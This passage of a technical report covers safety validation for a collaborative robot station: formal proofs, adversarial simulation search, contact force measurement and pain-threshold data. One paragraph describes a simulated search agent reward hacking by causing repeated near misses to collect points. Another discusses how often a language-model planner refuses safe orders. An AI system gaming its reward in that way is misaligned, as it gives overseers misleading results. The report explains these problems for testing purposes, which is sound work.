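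This is much stronger evidence than an accuracy score, but it depends on several conditions. The simulated person is in the robot's path for only 2.3 minutes an hour. At the gear-housing station, 30 ten-second handovers an hour would raise that to five minutes. If the failure rate grew in proportion, it would be about 2 × 10⁻⁶, which is only PL c. The researchers also removed test movements faster than 2 metres per second. All the test movements came from one person, so testing more random positions can't show how somebody else would move.

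Thumm and colleagues state that the figure is necessary but not sufficient for PL d, partly because the system has a single channel with no backup hardware. In every test on a real Franka arm, the robot stopped before the operator could reach it. The prediction took a median of 66 milliseconds on a computer with a powerful graphics card. A hand moving at 2 metres per second travels 13 cm in that time. The researchers leave guaranteed response times to future work.

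### When the model is wrong

The main objection to all these proofs is that they hold only if the person and the sensors behave as the model assumes. In the worked example, the shield allowed the step at 0.25 metres per second. If the assembler snatched at a falling bearing and her hand moved faster than about 3.5 metres per second, she could touch the housing before it stopped, even though the proof contained no mistake.

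Better models of people help only to a limited extent. Askarpour (2020), in *How to Formally Model Human in Collaborative Robotics*, concedes that a completely realistic model may not be a reasonable goal. Vicentini and colleagues note that earlier researchers who assigned probabilities to human behaviour had to invent their data. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) describes the alternative of treating the person as an adversary who always makes the worst possible move. This needs no data on typical behaviour, but it makes the robot cautious even around someone standing still, and the model must still set a maximum speed for the person.

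Defenders of formal methods reply that the robot can check the assumptions while it works. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026) restricts the proof to situations where the robot's estimate of the other party's behaviour is likely to be reliable. In a simulation of a vehicle and a pedestrian, the resulting filter interfered less than one verified by a standard statistical method. Thumm and colleagues use a monitor that checks for images and movements unlike the training data. When it detects one, the system briefly reuses its previous prediction.

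That monitor caught only 2 of the 436 failed predictions in the test. It is designed to detect unfamiliar inputs, and the test recordings resembled the training data, so the low count is not strong evidence that it works badly. But nearly all the errors occurred on inputs that seemed normal, where such a monitor gives no warning.

Whether a check helps also depends on how quickly the assumption can fail:

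| Assumption at the station | Check during operation | Soon enough? |
|---|---|---|
| The arm brakes as hard as the proof requires | Time every stop | Usually, because brakes tend to wear gradually |
| Hand measurements are at most 0.1 s old | Compare time stamps | Yes, if the arm brakes before the data get too old |
| Only one person is in the shared space | Count people with a second sensor | Usually, if it sees them before they come within reach |
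| Her hand moves at no more than 2 m/s | Measure its speed | Often not, because the hand may arrive before the arm stops |

The integrator has to either assume a higher maximum hand speed or keep any contact within the force and pressure limits. Most of the other assumptions can be checked automatically, and a failed check should stop the arm.

An integrator can also look for wrong assumptions before the station opens. *Plenty to FRET About* (2026), a study of requirements for robots that help people dress, cites a project that combined model checking, simulation and experiments on a manufacturing handover. If a collision that the proof ruled out happens in the simulation or the experiment, the team knows that one of its models is wrong and can use the recorded case to help find the error.

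## Simulation with virtual workers

A model checker can search every order of events at the gear-housing station, but only after engineers have reduced speeds and distances to a few levels. A simulator keeps that detail, calculating the positions of the arm, the housing and a simulated assembler every few hundredths of a second, so it can show the gripper passing 3 cm from her elbow. However, each run follows only one sequence of events, so the value of the test depends heavily on which sequences the team runs.

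### The parts of a virtual test

| Part | What it has to reproduce at the station |
|---|---|
| Robot and controller model | The arm's path, its program, its reaction time and its braking |
| Digital human model | The assembler's body, her reach and the actions she can take |
| Sensor model | What the scanner and camera detect, and how late |
| Safety criterion | Which states count as unsafe, such as contact above the force limit |
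| Scenario rule | What the simulated assembler does next |

Digital human models range from crude to elaborate. *Simulation-based Testing for Early Safety-Validation of Robot Systems* (Huck, Ledermann and Kröger, 2020) used a simple mannequin from a commercial robot simulator. It could combine five walking movements with six upper-body movements, and it walked at 1.6 metres per second. Its arms didn't move, so the software checked whether the robot entered the space they could reach. The mannequin in *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (Huck, Ledermann and Kröger, 2021) had jointed arms, so it could also reach around a fence or through an opening.

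Other groups use recorded human movements. *Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Human-Robot Systems* (Huck, 2024), a doctoral thesis at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, describes a tool by Bobka and colleagues that replays such recordings next to a simulated robot. The movements are realistic, but the team has to make new recordings to simulate different actions. Putting a real person into the simulation through virtual reality avoids that problem but turns the test into an experiment with participants.

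A laser scanner is fairly easy to simulate because its behaviour depends mostly on geometry and delay. The station's learned camera software is harder to simulate. The simulator can give the software computer-generated pictures, but it may recognize an apron in those pictures better or worse than a real one. The team can also assume a rate of missed detections. If the team assumes perfect detection, the test can't show what happens when the camera misses someone.

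### Why random trials are not enough

Suppose the assembler has 8 possible actions and the team wants to test every sequence of 6. There are 8⁶ = 262,144 sequences. At 10 seconds each, one computer would need about 30 days. Trying five walking speeds and five hand positions for every sequence would take about two years.

The team could run a random sample instead. If a share p of all sequences leads to a dangerous collision, the chance that N random runs include no such collision is (1 − p)ᴺ.

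| Share of sequences that are dangerous | Chance that 320 runs miss them all | Chance that 3,200 runs miss them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4% | almost 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 73% | 4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | 73% |

Random testing therefore works well on a badly protected station and poorly on a well-protected one, where the remaining hazards are rare.

### How risk-guided search works

Huck and his colleagues adapted a method called adaptive stress testing, which other researchers had used on aircraft and self-driving cars. The software treats the simulated worker as an adversary and searches for actions that would get the worker hurt. It scores how dangerous each run was and uses the score to choose the worker's actions in later runs. The score has to reward near misses, because accidents are too rare to guide the search by themselves.

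Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021), in *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation*, calculate the risk r at each moment as follows:

- r = 0 if the robot moves more slowly than a set speed, typically 250 mm per second.
- r = e^(−d) if it moves faster and is d metres from the worker.
- r = 1 + F/F_max if it moves faster and touches her, where F is the estimated force and F_max is the limit for that part of the body.

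The score for a run is the highest value it reaches. An arm that passes 2 metres away scores 0.14, one that passes at half a metre scores 0.61, and a contact at half the permitted force scores 1.5.

The formula leaves out how likely the worker is to behave that way, although risk normally includes probability. Huck explains that estimating this probability would take large amounts of data on each task. The score is therefore useful for finding hazards, but people still have to judge how much each one matters.

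The cut-off for slow robots is a more serious problem at the gear-housing station. A slow arm that presses a sharp edge against a trapped hand scores zero, as it does with the risk score by Katranis and colleagues. The formula also uses only force, so a sharp edge scores the same as a flat face at the same force. An integrator should lower the speed threshold and add a pressure limit before using the formula.

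The software chooses the worker's actions by Monte Carlo tree search, a method that builds up a tree of the sequences it has tried:

1. The simulation starts from the same state each time.
2. At each point it has visited before, the program either adds a new action or repeats one it has already tried there.
3. When it reaches a new point, it picks the remaining actions at random until the sequence ends or something unsafe happens.
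4. It uses the result to update the average score of every action along the path.
5. It resets the simulation and begins again.

The program repeats the action with the highest value of Q + c√(N/n). Q is the action's average score, N is the number of visits to that point in the simulation, n is how often the program chose the action there, and c sets how strongly the search favors actions it has rarely tried. Suppose that in ten visits the assembler leaned forward nine times, with an average score of 0.6, and stepped left once, scoring 0.3. With c = 0.2, leaning forward gets 0.81 and stepping left gets 0.93. The program therefore tries stepping left again, because one run is too little evidence to rule it out.

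### Tests on cells with planted flaws

In 2020, Huck and colleagues tested the method on a robot cell with a fence, a laser scanner and a light curtain. They created three flawed versions: one with a scanner field that was too narrow, one with a robot elbow that stuck out towards the light curtain, and one with a piece of fence missing. They ran each type of search ten times per flaw, with up to 200 sequences per run. Random search found the hazard in 14 of 30 runs, tree search in 28, and a variant that committed early to promising actions in 29.

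The next study used six cells and allowed 320 sequences per search, again with ten attempts per cell. A failed search counted as 320 sequences in the average.

| Cell and its flaw | Average sequences needed, guided | Average sequences needed, random | Failed attempts, guided | Failed attempts, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fence: feed opening too close to the robot | 16.3 | 37.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Sensor mat: leaves the sides of the cell uncovered | 131.6 | 203.4 | 1 | 4 |
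| Reduced speed: safe for arms but not for the head | 83.1 | 115.8 | 0 | 1 |
| Light curtain: robot stops too late | 14.9 | 28.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Two scanners: worker enters one field and reaches for the other robot | 69.4 | 174.3 | 0 | 2 |
| Heavy workpiece: speed limit ignores its weight | 24.6 | 71.1 | 0 | 0 |

Guided search was faster in every cell and failed once in 60 attempts, while random search failed seven times. If both methods were equally reliable, a difference at least that large would occur about 6% of the time. But the 2020 results were much more lopsided, so the advantage is probably real.

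The search's only failure was at the sensor mat, where it never found the dangerous collision on the left side. It found instead that the virtual worker could walk round the right side of the mat and touch the robot near its base. The robot moves slowly there, so the contact stayed below the force limit, but it still scored fairly high, and the search kept returning to that side.

Huck and colleagues had people who hadn't developed the method design the six cells, which makes it less likely that the hazards were conveniently easy to find. The tests were still narrow, because each sequence lasted only 1.6 seconds. The virtual worker could walk about 2.6 metres in that time, so she had to start close to the hazard. Even in 1.6 seconds, her 36 combined movements allow 2.8 trillion sequences. The search also ignored the direction of the robot's movement, so it counted contact with an arm that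 was moving away. Someone therefore has to replay each reported collision and decide whether it could really happen.

### Adding the rules of the work

When a real worker carries out a task, many sequences of actions are impossible. In the second 2021 study, a worker brings parts to a robot and a driverless vehicle takes them away. Four actions in sequences of six give 4,096 combinations. A simple diagram of which action can follow which reduces these to 266 by ruling out, for example, putting down a part before picking it up.

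Huck and colleagues then ranked the 266 sequences by how many slips separate each from the normal sequence. A slip is an action that the worker adds, leaves out, replaces or swaps with its neighbour. The simulator first ran the sequences at normal walking speed, with the part in its normal position. It then varied the speed and position in the riskiest sequences to see whether they could become worse.

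With 500 runs, the best version of the guided search found an average of 34 dangerous sequences, compared with 26.7 for random search. With 300 runs, it found 16.9 and random search found 17.2. The advantage probably disappeared because the researchers reserved up to 60% of the runs for the first pass, which is enough to try all 266 sequences with 500 runs but only 180 of them with 300. The mistakes that the guided search found with 300 runs were still more plausible, averaging 2.6 slips from normal work compared with 3.0 for random search.

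The thesis includes a cell based on one in a German car factory and much like the gear-housing station. The worker puts a bearing into a gearbox housing and presses a button, and the robot lowers a gearwheel into place. When the cell had no safeguards, random search found more dangerous sequences than guided search, which kept repeating a few very risky ones. Once the cell had a light curtain, guided search found more than random search, and the gap grew as Huck made the curtain respond faster. An integrator should therefore start with random runs, fix the hazards they reveal, and then use guided search to find rarer ones.

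Huck also combined simulation with a formal model. The model covers only the order of events, so software can search it completely and list every sequence that might be dangerous. The simulator then runs only those sequences.

| Cell | Possible sequences | Flagged by the formal model | Confirmed by simulation | Dangerous sequences the model missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser scanner with an override button | 17,441 | 22 | 21 | 1 |
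| Gearbox, no safeguard | 366 | 83 | 45 | 11 |
| Gearbox with light curtain | 366 | 83 | 13 | 0 |

Combining the formal model with simulation found more dangerous sequences than either kind of simulation-only search in all three cells. The sequences that the formal model flagged but the simulator didn't confirm may be false alarms, or the simulator may not have tried the speed that makes them dangerous. In one of the sequences the formal model missed, the worker reaches for a part and her elbow presses the button that starts the robot. Nobody had thought to include elbows in the formal model, but the simulator had the positions of her arm and the button. This is a good reason to run some simulations that the formal model hasn't filtered.

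### When the search exploits its own score

Another case study in the thesis tested a mobile robot on a factory floor. Ceiling cameras tracked the workers, and the robot's controller predicted where they would go. If that failed, scanners at the front and back were supposed to stop the robot. The virtual worker learned to wait until the robot was passing and then step into the gap between the two scanner fields, where neither scanner could prevent a collision.

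In one version, the virtual worker received points after every action. It learned to cause repeated near misses without ever colliding, because a collision ended the run and stopped it from collecting more points. Researchers call this reward hacking. Scoring each run only by its most dangerous moment almost eliminated the behaviour. A team that looked only at the rising scores might have thought the search was going well, so someone should watch a few of the highest-scoring runs.

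### Coverage-driven testing

Guided search concentrates on the places where it has already found danger, while coverage-driven testing tries to test every case on a list. Coverage is the number of cases tested divided by the number of possible cases, but it is hard to decide what counts as a case. Huck describes work by Araiza-Illan and colleagues, who measured coverage as the share of the robot's control code that the tests had run. Lesage and Alexander instead measured it by the arrangements of person and robot that had occurred.

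At the gear-housing station, the team might distinguish four positions of the assembler, five phases of the arm's movement, whether the gripper is full or empty, and whether the camera can see the assembler's hands. That makes 80 situations. If each random run produced one of them with equal probability, it would take about 400 runs on average to see them all, because later runs would mostly repeat situations already seen. Software that aims for the missing situations could cover all 80 in far fewer runs.

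Code coverage is a weak measure for the learned parts of the station. A neural network runs the same code whether or not it recognizes a crouching person, so a single picture could give nearly full coverage. Counting the situations tested is better, but 100% means only that each occurred at least once. The arm may have been slowing down when the assembler's hand was near it, and a test half a second earlier might have ended differently. Teams can combine situation counting with guided search by starting a short search from each of the 80 situations.

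### Digital twins and generated behaviour

Engineers have to keep a digital twin, like the one in the CSI:Cobot project, matched to the real machine. An ordinary planning model shows the station as it was designed, so it may not include later changes, such as a moved rack or a replaced scanner.

*Digital Twin based Test- and Verify Framework of Human-Robot Collaboration Solutions* (2024) proposes adding virtual people with AI-generated behaviour to test unusual cases without endangering workers or equipment. Its main conclusion is that developers need to pay more attention to human factors rather than concentrating mainly on the machinery.

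That conclusion is plausible, but a generator trained on recordings of ordinary shifts will mostly produce ordinary shifts, and may never produce the assembler's lunge for a rolling bearing. A search algorithm, on the other hand, will readily make her do things no worker would do. A reasonable compromise is to use the search to choose her actions and the generator to make her movements realistic.

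Huck also calls for more realistic virtual workers as the main improvement to his own work. His group is developing a graphical tool that lets users put together a worker's movements without programming. He says the techniques in the thesis aren't yet ready for real use.

### Benchmarks for learned policies and planners

A benchmark tests different systems on the same simulated tasks so that their results are comparable. For a learned control policy, the share of completed tasks is a poor measure of safety, because a robot can deliver a part and still hit a worker's wrist. The benchmark should also record contacts, forces and the smallest distance between the robot and the person. If developers trained the policy in the same simulator, it may have learned to exploit that simulator's simplifications, such as a human hand that never moves.

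A language-model planner also needs to be tested on whether it recognizes dangerous instructions. Some are dangerous in themselves, such as "skip the grip check, we're late". Others are dangerous only in some situations. "Present the next housing" is safe when the bench is clear, but the planner should wait if the assembler's hands are still inside the previous housing. The best test cases come in pairs that differ by one such fact, because a planner that only reacts to alarming words will treat both the same.

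The score has to include safe orders too, since a planner that refused everything would catch every dangerous order. Suppose a planner refuses 90% of dangerous orders and wrongly refuses 5% of safe ones. If one order in 1,000 is dangerous, the planner will wrongly refuse about 55 safe orders for every dangerous order it refuses. The assembler will soon learn to reword her orders until the planner accepts them.

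A planner can also pass such a test and fail at the station because the robot doesn't detect the hazard. Two of the real-robot trials by Sheetz and colleagues failed this way when a change in lighting hid the hazard from the robot. A written test that states "her hands are inside the housing" doesn't check whether the robot can detect them.

### How well simulated results carry over

The 2026 handover benchmark R2HandoverSim helps judge the gap between simulation and reality because Zhang and colleagues tested the same four methods in both. They tested each method in 150 handovers with people. The last column shows the approximate 95% margin of error for each physical result, assuming the handovers were independent.

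| Method | Simulation | With people | Difference | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent-Handover | 67.9% | 73.3% | +5.4 points | ±7 points |
| Contact-Handover | 66.2% | 56.7% | −9.5 points | ±8 points |
| FC-Handover | 59.6% | 63.3% | +3.7 points | ±8 points |
| Handover-VA | 51.9% | 60.0% | +8.1 points | ±8 points |

The simulation was off by about 7 points on average, which is close to what chance could produce. Only the drop for Contact-Handover, whose gripper got in people's way, is clearly larger than chance could explain. A benchmark like this can help a team discard a very poor method, but not choose reliably between two that score 66% and 68%. It also provides little information about injuries, which are far rarer than failed handovers.

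With even a small error in the robot model, every simulated run could end safely in a layout where the real arm would hit someone. For example, if the simulator assumes a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and the real system needs 0.2, the station's separation distance is 26 cm too short. The team should measure the real delays and stopping distances with the heaviest housing, enter them in the simulator, and repeat the tests whenever these values change.

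A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. After 500 random runs without a collision, the team can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.6% of the sequences in the model are dangerous. This isn't an accident rate, because assemblers don't choose their actions at random, and the dangerous sequences might include a shortcut that everyone takes. The calculation doesn't apply to a guided search, because its runs aren't a random sample. Huck and his colleagues stress in all their studies that their searches can find hazards but can't prove that a system is safe.

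The integrator can at least test the search by planting a flaw in the simulated station, such as a slower scanner or a gap in the protected area, and checking whether the search finds it. Even if the search finds the flaw in all ten of ten attempts, it could still miss that kind of flaw up to 26% of the time, at 95% confidence, so more attempts are worthwhile. The integrator should also vary the flaws, because a search that always finds a slow scanner may be unable to detect a trapped hand.

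Practitioners seem to see simulation as an aid to physical tests. Huck reports interviews with 16 experts from the German automation industry and an online survey of 28 more. Most wanted software that could analyse collisions in simulation, but fewer than half expected it to replace measurements on real robots entirely. Their caution is justified at the gear-housing station, where the force on a trapped hand depends on the exact edge of the casting, the robot's posture and how quickly its controller reacts.

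## Force and pressure measurements of contact

*Design, Validation, and Metrological Limits of Biofidelic Instrumentation in PFL Collaborative Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reviews 68 studies of the instruments used to measure contact. It reports that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 requires physical measurements to check the contact limits and doesn't accept simulations or calculations in their place. Engineers may use simulation to find likely points of contact, such as a place where the housing will trap a hand. The integrator then has to measure how hard the robot presses by having the real arm hit a device that gives way like a human body.

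### How the test works

*Experimental Comparison of Biofidel Measuring Devices* (Zimmermann, Huelke and Clermont, 2022) describes the usual instrument, which has a rubber or foam pad and a metal spring, one behind the other. A sensor measures the force, and a thin film records how the pressure spreads over the surface. The pad and spring together should compress as much as the body part they replace. Their combined stiffness k follows from 1/k = 1/k_pad + 1/k_spring, so a pad and a spring of 100 newtons per millimetre each have a combined stiffness of 50, the value assumed earlier for the assembler's hand. The formula gives only a first estimate, because a pad's stiffness also depends on the shape that presses into it.

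At the gear-housing station, the test has six steps:

1. The team takes the contact points from the risk analysis, such as a hand between the housing and the bench.
2. It chooses the spring and pad for that body part.
3. It fixes the instrument where the hand would be and lays the pressure film on top.
4. It runs the arm into the instrument with the heaviest housing, along the programmed path. *Safety Assessment of Rehabilitation Robots*, which describes the same test for therapy robots, gives the speed as that of normal use or the worst case.
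5. It records the force over time and the highest pressure, and repeats the run to see how much the results vary.
6. It compares the highest results with the limits for that body part.

ISO/PAS 5672 (ISO, 2023) details these measurements for industrial and professional service robots. It covers calibration, the position of the instrument, the analysis and the test report, with a pick-and-place robot and a mobile picker as worked examples. It also deals with gaps too narrow for the instrument, which are a likely problem under a housing. However, it has no method for identifying contact hazards, so a contact that the risk analysis missed will not be tested. It also excludes friction and shearing, so a housing that scrapes along a forearm would need a separate assessment.

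Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022), in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, classify a contact area of 0.5 square centimetres as sharp, and note that ISO/TS 15066 doesn't allow sharp shapes on a collaborative robot's surface. The housing edge in the earlier contact example had a contact area of 0.2 square centimetres, so the integrator should round or cover it before measuring force and pressure.

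To sell a robot arm as Class I, the manufacturer must show that the arm pushes with no more than 50 newtons, using a method in Annex E of ISO 10218-1, according to *Assessing Safety in Physical Human–Robot Interaction in Industrial Settings* (Samarathunga Mudiyanselage, Valori and colleagues, 2025). The integrator must still measure the complete application.

### Clamping and free impact

When the arm knocks a free hand aside, the force rises and falls within a fraction of a second. If the hand is lying on the bench, the force peaks briefly when the housing hits it and then holds steady as the housing clamps it against the bench, so the team has to check the peak and the steady force against separate limits.

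For a blunt surface on the back of the hand, Behrens and colleagues propose limits of 250 newtons for an impact and 150 newtons for clamping. A contact that peaks at 230 newtons and settles at 120 would pass, but one that peaks at 200 and settles at 160 would fail because it exceeds the clamping limit.

Free impacts are harder to measure because they are short. In the spring model used earlier, the contact lasts π√(μ/k) seconds, where μ is the reduced mass of hand and arm. This gives about 10 milliseconds for the free hand and 54 for the trapped one. An instrument that takes 1,000 readings a second takes only about ten during the free impact. Samarathunga Mudiyanselage and colleagues cite tests in which an instrument underestimated the peak whenever the impact was shorter than the instrument's response time.

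An instrument bolted to the bench also reads too high, because it can't recoil as a free hand would. ISO offers testers the choice of using an instrument with a movable measuring unit or converting the reading from a fixed one. With the same spring model, the conversion factor would be √(mₕ/(mₕ + mᵣ)), where mₕ is the mass of the hand and mᵣ is the mass of the robot arm with its housing. For a 0.5 kg hand and a 15 kg arm, the factor is 0.18, so a reading of 200 newtons becomes 36 newtons. If part of the forearm moves with the hand and the mass is really 2 kg, the converted force is 69 newtons. Testers who use the conversion should therefore report the hand mass they assumed, since it can nearly double the result.

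This also explains two pieces of advice that seem to conflict. IFA's *Analysis of force/pressure measuring instruments for uniform evaluation* (2020) recommends mounting the instrument as rigidly as possible so that results are comparable. Hartmann and colleagues find that rigid mounting produces unrealistic pressure spikes, and favour flexible or pendulum mountings. A rigid mounting is realistic for a hand trapped on a bench, but not for a hand in mid-air.

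### Where the limits come from

The limits come mainly from tests in which researchers pressed or struck volunteers until it began to hurt. In a study at the University of Mainz, Melia and colleagues pressed a small metal block against 100 people at 29 places on the body. Samarathunga Mudiyanselage and colleagues attribute the limits in ISO/TS 15066 to impact tests on these 100 people. Behrens and colleagues say the study supplied only the pressure limits for clamping, and that the force limits were preliminary estimates from the literature. Their account is probably right, since one of them also worked on the Mainz study.

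To replace the estimates, Behrens and his colleagues at Fraunhofer IFF in Magdeburg tested 112 people at 28 places on the body. For clamping, an operator turned a crank that pushed the block or a foam pad into the body at 1 mm per second. The volunteer held a switch that made the rod spring back when fully pressed. For impacts, a pendulum swung a little faster each time until the volunteer reported pain. Volunteers wore sleep masks and listened to nature sounds through headphones so that they wouldn't tense their muscles beforehand. The doctors ruled out tests on the neck muscle, so the proposed neck limits are the temple limits multiplied by 1.2.

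The volunteers differed widely. Blunt clamping on the back of the hand began to hurt at 114 newtons on average, with a standard deviation of 50. To turn such data into limits, the researchers fitted a curve for the share of people who feel pain at or below a force y:

F(y) = 1/(1 + e^(−(ln y − β)/α))

Here β sets the middle of the curve and α its spread. For the back of the hand, β is 4.67 and α is 0.28. The researchers then set the limit at the 75th percentile, as ISO/TS 15066 does for its clamping pressures. Solving their equation for other percentages shows what that choice means for blunt clamping:

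| Body part | 10% feel pain | 50% feel pain | 75% feel pain | Proposed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back of the hand | 58 N | 107 N | 145 N | 150 N |
| Forearm muscle | 42 N | 75 N | 99 N | 100 N |
| Temple | 10 N | 33 N | 61 N | 60 N |

At the proposed limit, about three in four people would feel some pain. The pain would be slight, because volunteers stopped the test as soon as pressure became painful, but integrators shouldn't tell workers that a station within the limits can't hurt them. To keep nine in ten people free of pain on the back of the hand, the limit would have to be 58 newtons, well under half the proposed one.

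Women felt pain at lower forces than men on the forearm, so the figures there depend on the share of men in the workforce, which was set at 70%. For an all-female team, the same equation gives about 84 newtons instead of 99. The researchers found this difference between men and women at 14 of the 24 places for which they calculated limits, but not on the back of the hand.

The samples are also small, with between 6 and 41 volunteers for each combination of body location and contact type. Eleven volunteers had the back of the hand clamped with the metal block, and the 95% confidence interval for that limit runs from 114 to 276 newtons per square centimetre.

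Other studies fill only some of the gaps. Park, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, tested 90 Korean men at 15 places on the body. Han, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, tested 40 men at 29 places. *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain* compared three sizes of metal block on 11 people, all men because the funder wanted to exclude differences between the sexes. Testing only men makes the results easier to interpret but less useful for protecting women. Samarathunga Mudiyanselage and colleagues add that volunteers are typically healthy adults, so the limits may not suit older workers or people with disabilities.

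### The dispute over pain

ISO/TS 15066 uses the onset of pain as its limit and rules out even slight injuries. Behrens and colleagues support using pain as the first measurable sign of harm, but they expect this limit to make robots slow and ask whether it is too cautious. Early studies suggest that bruising and swelling begin at about three times the force that causes the onset of pain. In the spring model, force is proportional to speed, so a limit just below bruising would let the flat face of the arm approach a trapped hand at 0.69 metres per second instead of 0.23.

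The factor of three is not a dependable margin. Samarathunga Mudiyanselage and colleagues describe drop tests on the skin of miniature pigs, in which damage stayed out of the deeper layer of skin when the force was at most 100 newtons, which is lower than several of the proposed pain limits. The pigs' skin and the shape of the falling object may explain the difference, but such variation is also why one factor can't cover every contact. Little is known about repeated impacts, and workers can't end a contact with a switch as test volunteers can.

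Pain is the better criterion for contacts that could happen in any shift, because nobody should have to do a job that regularly bruises them. The case for a higher limit is stronger for rare faults, but setting one would require injury data for each body part and contact shape, and hardly any exist.

### Repeatability between instruments and laboratories

IFA applied identical loads to three types of instrument, and their readings generally differed by 5% to 10%. The differences exceeded the manufacturers' stated measurement error because they came from the mechanical parts, and the stated error covered only the electronics. In the later paper by Zimmermann and colleagues, three instruments differed by 5% on average in peak force.

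Careless mounting can cause larger errors. Zimmermann and colleagues replaced the rigid mounting with springs and recorded peaks up to 18.7% lower. Adding 2.5 kg to the moving part of the instrument lowered the peak by about 10%. Both errors make a robot look safer than it is. If a reading were 18.7% too low, a contact measured at 200 newtons would really be 246 newtons.

Pressure readings are even less certain. Hartmann and colleagues report that commercial flat films stiffen the surface they cover and can saturate, meaning they stop responding above a certain pressure.

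*Analysis of Interlaboratory Safety Related Tests* (Scibilia, Valori and colleagues, 2021) compared results from the same test in several laboratories under slightly different conditions, because integrators had no clear procedure to follow. Samarathunga Mudiyanselage and colleagues say that results differ mainly because of the stiffness of the sensor, the robot's controller and the test set-up. *Proficiency Testing for Contact Force Evaluation in Collaborative Robot Systems* (Rathmair, Haspl and Hofbaur) proposed three rounds of comparison between laboratories to harmonize the method. ISO/PAS 5672 now sets a common procedure, which should reduce the differences in results but can't remove those caused by the instruments.

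An integrator can allow for measurement error by setting the passing threshold below the limit. If the instrument may read 10% low, a reading of 190 newtons could mean an actual force of 211, so with a limit of 200 the station should pass only if the reading is 180 or less.

Better procedures would also need more research on testing. Samarathunga Mudiyanselage and colleagues searched publications from 2010 to 2024 and found 658 papers on safety in physical contact with industrial robots. Of these, 453 proposed ways to make robots safer and only 98 dealt with modelling or measuring the contact. Many of the 98 model human tissue as a simple spring, and short impacts have received less attention than clamping.

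### Robots without a fixed path

The test depends on knowing where the arm will go. At the gear-housing station this is mostly known, although the arm adjusts the end of its path to the assembler's predicted reach. An arm run by a learned control policy can take a different path every time, and retraining can change all of those paths, so measuring contact force and pressure for some of its movements does little to predict them for others.

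Recording the policy at work and testing its fastest movements is a start, but a slower movement can be worse because the arm's effective mass changes with its posture and the direction of the blow. Samarathunga Mudiyanselage and colleagues cite work by Kirschner and colleagues, whose pendulum experiments supported a detailed calculation of this mass over the simplified one in ISO/TS 15066. Another group averages the mass over all directions, which is useful for comparing postures but would hide the direction in which the arm hits hardest.

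Several groups have mapped the collision force across the robot's workspace, first in two dimensions and later in three. An engineer can use such a map to find the highest speed that keeps the force below the limit at each point. A conventional controller then enforces that maximum speed wherever the policy moves the arm.

A complete map of a 1 × 0.6 × 0.5 metre space above the bench would cover 300 cubes with 10 cm sides. Testing each cube in six directions at three speeds would take 5,400 collisions, or 180 hours at two minutes each, and all of them would have to be repeated for a heavier gripper. Teams can measure a sample and calculate the rest. But calculated values don't count as proof under the standard, so teams should use the map to find the worst points and then measure those.

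A simpler method is enough for most stations. The integrator sets one speed limit for the whole area that people can reach, enforces it outside the learned software, and tests the arm at that limit in its worst posture with the worst object it may carry. The result remains valid after retraining, as long as the speed limit, arm, gripper and permitted objects stay the same. Like any single worst-case speed limit, this makes the robot slower. The separate limit on how hard the arm keeps pushing matters even more with a learned policy, because a policy that has never encountered a trapped hand may treat it as an obstacle to push through.

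### The lawsuit against Figure AI

Humanoid robots make these measurements more urgent, because their hands move at the height of a person's head. Behrens and colleagues propose a limit of 90 newtons for a blunt impact to the temple, compared with 250 newtons for the back of the hand.

In November 2025, the former head of product safety at Figure AI, an American maker of humanoid robots, sued the company in federal court in California. He alleges that the company fired him after he warned managers that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. Figure AI says that it fired him for poor performance and that his allegations are false.

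Contact measurements could establish how hard the robots hit if reported with the arm's speed and posture, the body part the instrument represented, and how the instrument was mounted. A complaint gives one side's account, and neither it nor the company's denial establishes the force of contact.

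## Experiments with human participants

Assemblers may look away from the arm, get tired or cover a scanner to avoid unwanted stops. Bench tests with a force sensor don't show how often this happens, and the integrator can find out only by watching people work. Experiments can also show whether people understand what the arm is about to do, and whether they rely on the arm when they shouldn't.

### How researchers set up the experiments

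Most experiments compare versions of a robot. In a within-subject comparison, every participant works with every version, so differences between people, such as how cautious they are, affect the results for each version equally. Researchers usually vary the order of the versions, because people get better with practice. Some also don't tell participants which version is running. *Visual Proactivity* (2026) did this with 30 people who moved around a mobile robot that used different navigation strategies. Participants who have tried two versions can still often guess which one the researchers built.

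A robot might not fail during a one-hour session, so researchers who want to study reactions to failure stage it. Sometimes a hidden operator controls the robot, an arrangement known as Wizard of Oz. If a staged failure would be dangerous, participants can interact with a simulated robot in virtual reality (VR).

| Measure | What researchers record | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Distance kept | How close the person lets the robot come | Whether she stays away out of fear or because she has no reason to come closer |
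| Reaction time | Delay between a signal and her response | Whether she would notice the signal while busy |
| Gaze | Where she looks, and for how long | Whether she understands what she sees |
| Workload scale, usually NASA-TLX | Her ratings of six aspects of the work, such as mental and physical demand | When the demand was highest |
| Awareness test, such as SAGAT | Her answers about the situation while the task is paused | What she would do with that knowledge |
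| Trust scale | Her ratings of statements about the robot | Whether she checks what it does |

Some of these measures are hard to use near a real robot. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) interrupted movements in a simulation to ask participants about the robot. It dropped these questions when 15 people controlled a physical arm, because stopping the arm mid-movement would have disrupted the interaction and raised safety risks.

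Asking people for ratings can also produce polite answers. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared feedback that participants volunteered with feedback that the system requested. Requested feedback was more frequent (9.2 responses on average, compared with 5.2) and more uniformly positive. Volunteered feedback was a much better guide to how safe people felt, although the estimate of the difference was imprecise. An integrator running a trial should therefore give assemblers an easy way to object at any moment, such as a button, as well as a form at the end.

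### Following a robot that has just failed

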